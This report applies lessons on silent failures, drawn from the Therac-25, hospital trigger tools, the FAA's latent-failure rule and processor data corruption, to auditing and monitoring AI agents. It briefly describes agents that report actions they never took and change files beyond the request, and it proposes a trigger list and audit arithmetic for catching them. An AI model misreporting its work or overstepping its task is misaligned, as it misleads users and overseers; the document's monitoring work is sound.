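The Marietta physicist phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers called back and said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL accepted that the patient had received an overdose and blamed a switch that senses the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it could "only suspect" the cause. It still modified the switch system and wrote to hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

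Three months later, a woman in Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. A hospital physicist later wrote that, because of AECL's figure, nobody had believed it was an overdose. AECL answered the hospital's enquiry with two pages of reasons why its machine could not be responsible. It added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it knew about Hamilton and, since November, about a lawsuit from the Marietta patient.

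AECL's letter treated a lack of reports as evidence of safety. The master of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* made a similar inference on 6 March 1987. He had no indicator on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut and relied on his officers to report problems, so he took their silence to mean that the doors were shut. The ferry sailed with them open and capsized just outside Zeebrugge harbour, and 193 people died.

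### How a hospital physicist reproduced the fault

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, which an independent engineering firm ruled out. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory, and the machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction on the form for another patient, who felt "fire" on the side of his face and died three weeks later.

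Hager took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. After many attempts they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. He first measured a dose of 804 rads, then realized that his instrument had saturated too. After adjusting it, he estimated the dose at more than 4,000 rads. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster. They then measured 25,000 rads.

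The case depended on a detailed report, so reports are sometimes indispensable. But Hager had to rely on the operator's memory because the machine kept no usable log. In 1987 hospitals asked AECL for a printed record of what the machine did, and the company's representative replied that memory limits made this impossible. The machine at Marietta could print the treatment data, but someone had disabled the function. Failures of AI agents are easier to investigate in this respect because a trajectory preserves every tool call. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so repeating the run may not reproduce the failure, but an investigator can still read what happened the first time.

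### The older machine that hid the defect

AECL had borrowed some of the Therac-25's software from an earlier model, the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, tried and failed to reproduce the fault on his own Therac-20. Whenever new students started using that machine, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. New students make unusual mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. Two months after his failed attempt, Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same defect.

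The software error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in a dangerous state. AECL reused code from the older machines in the Therac-25 but left out some of this hardware and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis also excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Years of safe operation with the older machines showed that the code and the circuits were safe together, though they seemed to confirm that the code was sound on its own.

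The protective circuits worked well, but they also hid the defect. In the terms of the first section, the error occurred repeatedly but never led to a failure of the treatment. Its only visible sign was a blown fuse, which looked like an electrical problem. To keep the protection without losing the information, engineers have to investigate what triggered a defence every time it intervenes.

The same applies to agents. A harness may reject a malformed tool call and let the model try again, or refuse a refund above a fixed limit. These checks are sensible, but the final success rate doesn't show how often they were needed. If a developer later moves the same model and prompt to a harness without them, old faults can turn into failures. Counting rejected calls and blocked actions by type would warn developers of these faults, as the blown fuses did in Chicago.

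Repairing one software defect did not make the Therac-25 safe, because a different software error caused the January 1987 overdose in Yakima. The FDA then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, and the final changes also included a circuit that stops the beam after one overly strong pulse, whatever the software does.

### What has to happen before a report counts

A user report helps only if somebody notices the harm, attributes it to the right cause and finds someone who believes them. The Therac-25 patients noticed the harm because they were in pain. Their doctors mostly failed to identify the cause, since none of them had seen an overdose of this size and the console showed a low dose or none. AECL, the manufacturer, did not believe the reports. The reports also didn't reach anyone who could compare them. At the time, the FDA's reporting rules covered manufacturers and importers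 but not hospitals. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

Leveson and Turner write that the patients' reactions were the only real indications of how serious the problem was. When an agent fails to add a bag to a booking, no injury reveals the error. The traveller has to notice that a bag she believes she booked is missing, and she may then blame the website or herself. If she complains, the support staff will find a log with no errors and a closing message that confirms the bag, just as AECL's engineers ran tests that found nothing wrong.

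### Voluntary reports and sampled records in hospitals

Medical researchers have measured how much harm goes unreported by checking random samples of patient records for it, whether or not anyone complained. Reading every page takes too long, so reviewers use a list of triggers, which are easily spotted entries that often accompany harm, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger does not prove that anything went wrong, but reviewers use it to decide where to read closely.

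The best-known list is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, developed in 2003. In the version that IHI (2008) published for British hospitals, two reviewers, often nurses, spend at most 20 minutes on each record, however long it is. When they find a trigger, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a physician has to agree with their findings. IHI revises the list with experience, and in the second edition it dropped triggers that had proved of little use. *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* calls the accuracy of individual triggers secondary to the sampling and the structured review.

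Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, compared this method with two others on the same 795 records. The records came from three large American hospitals with established safety programmes. One rival was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting, and the other was a set of official indicators that a computer extracts from billing and discharge codes. Together the three methods found 393 cases of harm:

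| Severity of harm | Trigger tool | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, prolonged the stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **354** | **35** | **4** |

The breakdown by severity is from American Medical News (2011). Voluntary reports included 1% of the cases and none of the deaths. The three columns add up to 393, so either no case appears in two columns or the total includes some cases twice. The ranking is the same either way.

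At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed everything on file about the sampled patients, and Classen and colleagues judged each method against that review. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the automated indicators identified 5.8%, and voluntary reports identified none. The tool raised no false alarms, but a physician had already filtered its results, so this does not show that the triggers alone were precise. Several of the researchers worked at the institute that created the tool. All the methods, including the separate team's review, also relied on what somebody had written down, and the researchers regard their total as a minimum.

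A national audit found a higher but still low share. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes how auditors of the US health department started from cases of harm they had already identified among patients discharged in October 2008. Roehr's *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events* (2012) gives the sample as 780 randomly chosen patients of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The auditors then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, and those systems had captured an estimated 14% of the cases.

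Staff were no more likely to report severe cases. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, they had reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 25% of all cases were of a kind that staff usually report, but they had not reported these. In another 61%, staff had not considered the event something to report. American Medical News (2012) lists the reasons, including that there was no perceptible error (12% of cases), that the harm was an expected side effect (12%) and that such events happen often (8%). In 5% of cases, the symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

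Even when a fault recurs, a 14% reporting rate may not be enough to reveal it. If each case had an independent 14% chance of being reported, ten cases would produce at least one report with a probability of 1 − 0.86^10, or 78%. But for the reasons above, the chances are not independent. Staff who see a type of harm as normal will fail to report the tenth case just as they failed to report the first. So reports can be good at revealing a fault that people recognize and almost useless for one they don't, and a manager can't tell from the number of reports which situation she is in.

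Reports are still useful for more than counting events. The hospital administrators knew that their figures were incomplete but valued the staff's accounts of what happened, as Hager valued the operator's. Even so, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after only 5.

### How far users report the failures of AI

The closest equivalent for AI is Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT conversations. By their figures, a monitor that registered every complaint, including those in the mixed cases, would detect at most 21% of the failed conversations. This is close to the hospital figures but measures something different, since reacting in a chat is much easier than filing a formal report.

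The conversations come from WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their anonymized chats be published. From about 478,000 English conversations, Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew their 100,000 at random. Each first read 100 conversations to settle on the types of failure. They used models for the labelling because checking a single answer about computer code or an obscure subject can take a person hours of research.

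The labelling had two stages. First, three models marked each turn for 50 signals about the AI, such as contradicting itself, and 13 about the user, such as repeating a request. Then a model used only a short summary of these marks to decide whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. Potts and Sudhof chose this design because it produced the most agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 when the models read the summaries and 0.62 when they read the conversations.

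The higher figure is less reassuring because both models worked from the same summary, which left them less to disagree about. Kappa was only 0.49 on the underlying question of whether an answer contained a factual error. The two models also seem to have differed on about 12% of cases, not the 6% that the paper infers from its figure of 94% agreement. That figure is an average over four mutually exclusive labels, and each disagreement counts against two of them. Above all, these figures compare models with each other, and the paper gives none for agreement with human experts.

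Mistaken labels would also inflate the share of invisible failures. If a model wrongly marks a good answer as a failure, the user will usually not have complained, so the case counts as invisible. The main finding would hold even if half of the 49,368 invisible failures were not failures at all, because invisible ones would still make up 65% of the rest.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a solution and without comment. The next most common are the "silent mismatch", where the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant, and the "confidence trap", where the user accepts a wrong answer delivered with certainty. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know the subject. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under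 10% with the newer models they also tested. Part of this drop could be an artefact, because the judge was far more capable than the old models but not the new ones, and it may overlook errors that it would make itself.

### A trigger list for agent trajectories

These 63 signals resemble a trigger list, but they all describe conversations rather than tool calls. Many also require a judgement as hard as the original question. A nurse can easily see that a patient received an antidote, but a model needs the right answer to identify a "factual error".

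Hospital triggers work partly because they record a reaction. A doctor who orders an antidote has noticed a problem and treated it, even if she never files a report. An agent's trajectory contains fewer such reactions, so a list of triggers for agents should include what happens to the records afterwards. The following list is a proposal based mostly on the failures described so far, and it would need testing.

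| Trigger | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| The closing message announces an action that no successful tool call matches | Whether the action took place |
| The user asked for more changes than the agent made | Which request the agent dropped, and why |
| A tool returned an error or an empty result and the agent carried on | Whether later steps relied on the missing information |
| The agent changed an account or file that the user did not mention | Whether the task required the change |
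| The harness shortened the conversation or a filter stopped a model | What was lost, and where the final answer came from |
| A member of staff edited the same record within a week, or the user came back about it | Whether they were repairing the agent's work |

The second row covers a gap in the hospital tool, which looks for harm from care that patients received but not from care they should have received. The traveller's missing bag is an omission too, but it is easier to find than a missed treatment because her request is in the trajectory and the booking is in the database.

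A reviewer should give more weight to tool results and database entries than to the agent's own account. The model under review writes the closing message, whereas several people and instruments contribute to a hospital record. On the Therac-25, the reassuring dose reading came from sensors that the overdose had saturated.

Reviewers of agent runs can also organize their work the way the hospital procedure does. They draw runs at random, including ones nobody complained about, spend a fixed time on each, and pass suspected failures to a second person who knows the task. They should also read some runs that contain no triggers from beginning to end, because otherwise they can't tell what the trigger list misses. The next section covers how many runs to sample, and a later one describes a deployment in which human reading was the best detector.

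## Aviation's rule on latent failures and the arithmetic of inspection

Aircraft engineers have long had to decide how often to look for faults that nobody would otherwise notice, and part of the arithmetic they use also works for samples of agent runs. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve for a thrust reverser, a device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then occurred, and the two faults together deployed the reverser in flight. The aircraft crashed, killing 223 people.

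The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited this accident as a reason for proposing a new rule. The proposal, *System Safety Assessments* (2022), also cites a USAir Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, probably after a malfunction in the system that moves the rudder. It also describes faults from airlines' service reports that needed only one more failure to become dangerous, such as a broken control switch for a fire extinguisher, which would have mattered only if an engine had caught fire.

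### What the 2024 rule requires

The final rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024 and applies to manufacturers seeking certification for large aircraft. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a latent failure as one "that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The draft had called a failure latent if it was not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance staff. The FAA changed the wording after Brazil's regulator pointed out that mechanics do find latent failures during scheduled inspections. The new definition considers only whether a failure is detected or annunciated when it occurs, and this report uses "silent failure" in the same way for agents.

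The rule sets limits according to how severe a failure's consequences would be. It states the limits in words, and the guidance gives approximate numbers.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
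| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. Manufacturers must also eliminate, as far as practical, every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic result, and minimize the time that any remaining one can stay hidden. The latent-failure requirement does not apply if the system would meet the limits in the table even with the latent failure already present.

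The strictest requirements cover the Lauda Air pattern, in which two failures together are catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show that:

- it is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a monitor that would reveal the hidden failure;
- once one latent failure has occurred, the average probability of a catastrophe from all later active failures is remote;
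- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

Here an active failure is one that is evident when it occurs, whereas Reason uses the term for unsafe acts by people. The table's limit for catastrophes still applies. If the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other component may fail only about once in a million hours, because the product of the two probabilities can be at most one in a billion. A design that only just met the second and third conditions would reach 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the limit.

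These conditions are necessary because a fleet-wide average can hide a dangerous aircraft. Suppose a hidden fault is present on one flight in a million, and that on such a flight the remaining component fails once in 1,000 hours. The average risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophes. But on an aircraft with the hidden fault, the risk is 1 in 1,000 in every hour of flight. The FAA calls this the specific risk, and the second condition rules out such a design.

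Researchers who measure AI agents face the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

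The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) published its counterpart first, as *CS-25 Amendment 24* in January 2020. Nearly every organization that commented on the FAA's draft asked for it to match EASA's rule more closely, and the FAA revised it to do so. The draft would have applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to all significant latent failures. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would then apply no matter how many other failures an accident required, so the final rule applies the limit only to pairs of failures, and the guidance suggests it for the rest. The two rules now differ mostly in wording. The American rule came 33 years after the Lauda Air crash, although by 2022 the FAA had already been applying most of its criteria to individual aircraft designs for about 15 years.

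### How often to inspect a hidden fault

Suppose a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. A mechanic checks it every τ hours, always finds any fault, and repairs it immediately. The probability that the part has failed s hours after a check is 1 − e^(−λs), which is close to λs when λs is small. The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one check to about λτ just before the next. Its average over the interval is half the maximum, or about λτ/2, which is also the fraction of the time that the hidden fault is present.

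| Interval between checks (λ = 1 in 100,000 hours) | Probability just before a check (λτ) | Average fraction of time (λτ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The guidance uses the middle column. Under this rule, a design is acceptable if the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time is at most 1 in 1,000. Exposure time is the interval between one moment when the part is known to work and the next. The part in the table would need a check at least every 100 hours. This limit is stricter than a limit on the average, and it suits the concern with specific risk because the last flight before an inspection is the most dangerous.

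The formula also assumes that the check never misses a fault. If each check finds a fault with probability r, each miss leaves it in place for another τ hours, and the fraction becomes λτ(1/r − 1/2). For r = 60% and checks every 1,000 hours, the fraction is about 1.2% instead of 0.5%.

The FAA accepts a longer interval between inspections where meeting the 1-in-1,000 limit would require mechanics to do complex work on the flight line, because that work raises the risk of mistakes. It prefers monitors that alert the crew to failures. Its second choice is automatic self-tests or pilot checks before the first flight of the day, and it ranks both above scheduled maintenance at long intervals. Where scheduled inspections are necessary, the 2024 rule makes them a binding limitation of the aircraft's certificate; previously, they were a matter of industry practice.

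### How many agent runs to audit

The simplest way to inspect agents' work is an audit, in which a reviewer reads a random sample of runs and decides whether each result was correct. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, 1 run in 500 is silently wrong, and reviewers audit 1% of the runs.

1. In a week the agent completes 70,000 runs, of which about 140 are wrong.
2. The reviewers audit 700 runs. If they recognize every error, they find 1.4 on average.
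3. The probability that a given audited run is correct is 0.998, so the probability that all 700 are correct is 0.998^700, or about 25%.
4. The reviewers therefore find at least one error with a probability of about 75%, while nearly all of the 140 errors reach users.

If reviewers recognize only 60% of the errors they read, the chance of finding an error in an audited run falls from 0.2% to 0.12%. The probability of finding at least one in a week is then 1 − 0.9988^700, or about 57%. Reaching 95% would take about 2,500 audits, or 25 days at 100 a day, and by then the agent will have made about 500 errors.

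When reviewers check only a small sample, many errors occur before they catch one. Each error has a 1% chance of being in the sample and, if sampled, a 60% chance of being recognized, so reviewers catch 0.6% of errors. On average, the first error they catch is the 167th to occur. The error rate and the number of runs don't change this average, but they determine how long the wait is. In the example it is about eight days. A small firm with 100 runs a day and the same percentages would wait more than two years.

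Auditing 5% of runs would cut the average to 33 errors, but 100 audits a day would take 33 hours if reviewers spent on each the full 20 minutes that the hospital record reviews allow. Trigger lists can direct extra audits to suspicious runs, but the error rate among those runs isn't the rate among all runs.

As with hospital incident reports, the errors that reviewers miss may not be a random 40%. Reviewers might always recognize six kinds of error out of ten and never the other four. The probability for one week is still 57%, but no amount of auditing will reveal those four kinds. A team can check for this by planting known errors of different kinds and recording which ones its reviewers miss.

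### What a clean record proves

Suppose the reviewers find nothing in 700 audits. In the example, this happens in a quarter of all weeks even if they recognize every error, so it is weak evidence that the agent has improved. A standard way to interpret such a result is the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which n trials would all succeed only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

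With 700 clean audits, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 in 700, or 1 in 233. The agent could still be making 300 errors a week, more than twice the number in the example. If reviewers recognize only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 500 a week.

Testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation demands. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that no statistical method avoids this problem for life-critical software. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix faults, but that also takes far too long at such low rates. They can run several independently written versions, but then they have to show that the versions fail independently, which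 the section on the Knight–Leveson experiment discusses.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using probability to represent an engineer's degree of belief. If all failure rates seem equally likely before testing, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another x hours is t/(t + x). A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of surviving another thousand. To be much more confident, the engineer needs strong evidence from before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good design methods or experience with similar products could supply enough. By the same reasoning, a thousand correct runs justify only even odds that the agent in the example will get all of the next thousand right, which it completes in less than two and a half hours.

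The FAA recognizes this limit. It says in its guidance that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and that manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find mistakes in the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more serious. The FAA also classes mistakes by designers, crews and mechanics as errors, not failures, and considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. An agent's wrong decision is more like these mistakes than like a worn valve, so aviation's practice gives little support for assigning it a rate in advance.

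Most agents don't need to be as safe as an airliner, though. An operator who would accept 1 silent error in 1,000 runs needs 3,000 clean runs, and an agent can do many runs at the same time. But somebody must be able to tell whether each result is right, the test tasks must resemble real ones, and the agent must stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that any change to the model, a prompt or a tool may invalidate earlier evidence, and that developers have to retest the affected parts. Auditing 3,000 runs at 100 a day takes a month, so a team that rewrites its prompt every week may never collect enough evidence about one version.

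Pan and colleagues also note that records of AI failures seldom include exposure, the number of runs, hours or tool calls over which the failures occurred. They therefore use published incidents to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The FAA's formula would likewise be unusable if airlines counted broken valves but not flight hours.

### Faults that persist and errors that happen once

A failed aircraft part stays failed until a mechanic repairs it, and a defective processor can go on miscalculating until its operator screens it. More frequent inspection shortens that period, which is why the formula includes the interval τ. An agent's error is usually confined to a single run, and the next run may well be correct. Auditing ten times as often leaves the error rate in the example at 1 in 500, because the auditor finds a wrong result, with no broken part to repair. She can sometimes correct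 the result, for example by adding the traveller's missing bag before the flight. But if reviewers catch 0.6% of errors, they can correct fewer than one of the week's 140.

Audits mainly provide an estimate of the error rate, and a small sample gives a rough one. If reviewers read 700 runs, find one error and miss none, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 126. The rate falls only if somebody then changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the harness.

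That is easier when an error recurs. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a score they call outcome consistency. They run the same task several times, take the fraction p of successes and calculate (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that the agent always fails is much like a broken part, because a developer can reproduce the failure, make a repair and check that it worked. If the agent fails one time in ten, the score is 0.64, and a developer who repeats the run will usually see it succeed.

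Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months. But their overall reliability score partly depends on whether an agent takes similar steps each time, so an agent that reaches correct results by different routes can score lower. This makes the score a poor guide to how often users receive wrong results.

The inspection formula applies to the permanent parts of an agent deployment, such as monitors, logs and permission checks, which stay broken after a failure until someone notices. Suppose a monitor fails once every 1,000 hours on average, and the operator tests it once a day with a planted bad run. The monitor will be broken for about 24/2,000, or 1.2%, of the time. With hourly tests, the figure is 0.05%.

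A dead monitor and a dangerous action by the agent are also the kind of failure pair that the 2024 rule addresses. If the agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 hours and the operator tests the monitor daily, an unguarded attempt should occur about once in 83,000 hours, but only if the two failures are independent. The FAA counts a set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. FirstEnergy's alarm program might not have met that standard, because the strain on the grid that made the alarms necessary may also have helped to stop them.

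## Silent data corruption in the processors of Meta, Google and Alibaba

Like the aircraft valve, a defective processor stays defective until somebody replaces it. But it gives the right answer most of the time, as an AI agent does, so one passed check is weak evidence about the next input. Most software relies on each core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, either computing correctly or stopping. Engineers at Meta, Google and Alibaba have found cores that keep running and sometimes compute incorrectly.

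### One wrong power on core 59

Facebook, now Meta, stored files in compressed form and decompressed them on request with Spark, a system that spreads a job over many machines. Before decompressing a file, the program computed its size and skipped the file if the result was zero, since a valid file is never empty. The computation wrongly returned zero for some files with content, so the program skipped them without an error message, leaving them missing from the database. The loss was noticed only when another application looked for those files and failed.

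Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, describe how engineers from several teams narrowed down the cause:

1. They turned on logging at every step on every machine involved, which led them to one machine. Its system logs were clean, and Facebook's health monitoring showed nothing wrong.
2. They reproduced the failure on that machine alone, but only sporadically, because the job ran in many parallel threads. When they ran a single thread, the failure became consistent for certain values on one core, number 59.
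3. After a few more attempts they had a single computation. The program needed 1.1 to the power of 53, without the decimals, which is 156. Core 59 returned 0 every time, yet it computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly.
4. The program was in Scala, a language that becomes machine instructions only while it runs, so the engineers could not step through it with their usual debugger. They extracted the machine instructions, about 430,000 lines, and cut them down to 60 that still produced the error. Stepping through those 60 lines led them to the faulty instruction.

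The fault therefore needed a particular core and particular numbers, and not all the wrong results were zero.

| Computation on core 59 (decimals dropped) | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1^3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^−3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |

The last error is harder to notice than a zero because a file size that is 22% too large looks normal, and the program would have gone on to write a damaged file. As at the hospital in Tyler, engineers could explain the failure only after someone could reproduce it reliably. They then ran the 60 lines of code on other machines and found more defective ones.

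### How many processors miscompute

*Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021), describes a data-analysis job that began to give wrong answers after a correct change to a software library. The changed library relied more heavily on some rarely used instructions, which a few cores carried out wrongly. The paper calls such cores "mercurial" and reports a few per several thousand machines, but does not give the size of the fleet.

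People found many of these cores after teams running different services kept blaming the same machines for corrupting their data, although the standard diagnostics found nothing wrong. About half of the machines that people suspected turned out to have a mercurial core. The rest were a mix of false alarms and faults that nobody could reproduce. Google's engineers often had to write a new test to make a suspect core fail. AECL, by contrast, had taken its failure to reproduce an overdose as evidence that the Therac-25 was safe.

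The most precise figures come from Alibaba. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than a million processors in 28 data centres, tested over 32 months with 633 programs from the manufacturer. Of every 10,000 processors, 3.61 were defective. Tests before the machines went into service caught 90% of the defective processors, most of them at the last stage, when staff reinstalled the system software. Regular tests in production caught the other 10%, including some processors that had passed several earlier rounds.

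All of these chips had passed factory testing. The share of defective chips that escape it can't be calculated from them, because the manufacturer did not publish how many it caught. Alibaba's own tests also missed some defective chips. Its engineers sometimes noticed that a server had more errors than its neighbours and traced the problem to the processor, which took weeks in one case. A few of these processors passed every test in the manufacturer's set.

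| Source | Size of the fleet | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Not published | A few cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Hundreds of processors |
| Meta, 2022 | Described as millions of machines | About 1 device in 1,000 |
| Alibaba, 2023 | More than a million processors | 1 processor in about 2,800 |

Later estimates repeat the figure of one in a thousand. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos et al., 2025), a study by the University of Athens and Meta, attributes it to Meta, Google and Alibaba, although that figure is nearly three times the rate Alibaba measured.

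The rates may differ for several reasons. Google counted cores, while the others counted processors or devices. The processor model matters even more. Alibaba's rates for nine designs from one manufacturer ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000, so two companies that bought different processors could report very different rates even if they tested identically. Their tests also differed. In about half of Alibaba's defective processors the defect affected every core, a pattern Google considered rare, and Wang and colleagues think their tests were better at finding faults in how cores share data. They also counted a processor only if the manufacturer confirmed the defect, which lowers the rate. Longer observation raises it, because chips wear out. Meta's engineers ran the same computation on one device every day, and it first failed after six months.

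None of these rates measures how many results are wrong. In the Alibaba study, some defective processors erred once in 100 minutes on a given test and others hundreds of times a minute. One defective processor caused a service to report 26 cases of invalid data in about four and a half hours. Chatzopoulos and colleagues point out that nobody has published how often programs in a large fleet end with corrupted output. They try to estimate this by simulating defects in the arithmetic circuits of five processor designs, running programs to the end, and combining the results with Meta's records of defective chips.

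They chose arithmetic circuits because a defect there is the most likely to stay silent. A defect in the circuits that decode instructions usually crashes the program. Floating-point units, which compute with decimal numbers, rarely affect which instruction runs next, so a program using a defective one runs to the end and produces a wrong number. Ordinary crash monitoring catches the defects that cause crashes, so those that remain are mostly silent.

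### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Operators look for these defects with known-answer tests, which are tasks whose correct result is already known. That result has to come from somewhere other than the machine under test. One of Google's cores encrypted data wrongly and reversed the error when decrypting, so the data came back intact on that core but as gibberish on any other machine. Checksums, covered in the section after next, have a similar gap, because a checksum computed from a wrong value will match that value.

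*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods that Meta uses to find processors that silently corrupt data. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for repairs, software upgrades or other reasons, so it can run long and disruptive tests. Ripple runs very short tests alongside live work on the same machine. Engineers adjust the amount of testing for each kind of work so that it barely slows that work. The paper's figures are for one family of processor defects.

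| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 68 million since it began | 2.5 billion a month |
| Average length of a test (total time divided by number of tests) | About a minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of all detected defects that it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this method finds | 23% | 7% |
| Speed | 5 to 6 months to cover the fleet | 15 days to find the 70% that both can find |

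The 7% of defects that Fleetscanner misses appear when a core switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which does not happen during a long uninterrupted test.

Dixit and colleagues write that Ripple needs much less test time in total, but they compare Ripple's monthly total (100 million seconds across the fleet) with Fleetscanner's lifetime total (4 billion). If Fleetscanner's lifetime is about three years, it uses roughly 110 million seconds a month, nearly the same as Ripple. Ripple's real advantage is that it can check the whole fleet for a newly discovered kind of defect within a couple of weeks.

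The two coverage figures also allow a rough estimate of how many defects both methods missed, with a calculation that ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find 93 and 77 defects, with 70 in common, the estimated total is 93 × 77 / 70, or about 102. The searches found 100 between them, so about two would remain. But the true number is probably higher, because the searches are not independent. Meta's engineers adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so a defect that one set of tests cannot trigger is likely to escape the other as well. A manager with two reviewers of agent runs can make the same estimate, which may also be too low if the reviewers trained together.

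A good test can pass a defective processor if the conditions are wrong. One of Alibaba's processors made errors in a certain test only above 59°C, which is within its normal working range, and several days of testing below that temperature produced none. On some processors the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. As a result, one test failed only if a more strenuous test had run just before it and heated the chip.

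Giving every test equal time is wasteful. In one part of Alibaba's fleet with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues designed Farron, a system that gives more time to the tests that have found faults before, runs them on a hot processor, and slows down live work if the processor gets hotter than usual. In their evaluation, it cut a round of testing from 10.6 hours to about 1 hour and found more of the known errors. But they evaluated it on processors they already knew to be faulty, and favouring tests that have found faults before may make it slower to notice a new kind of defect.

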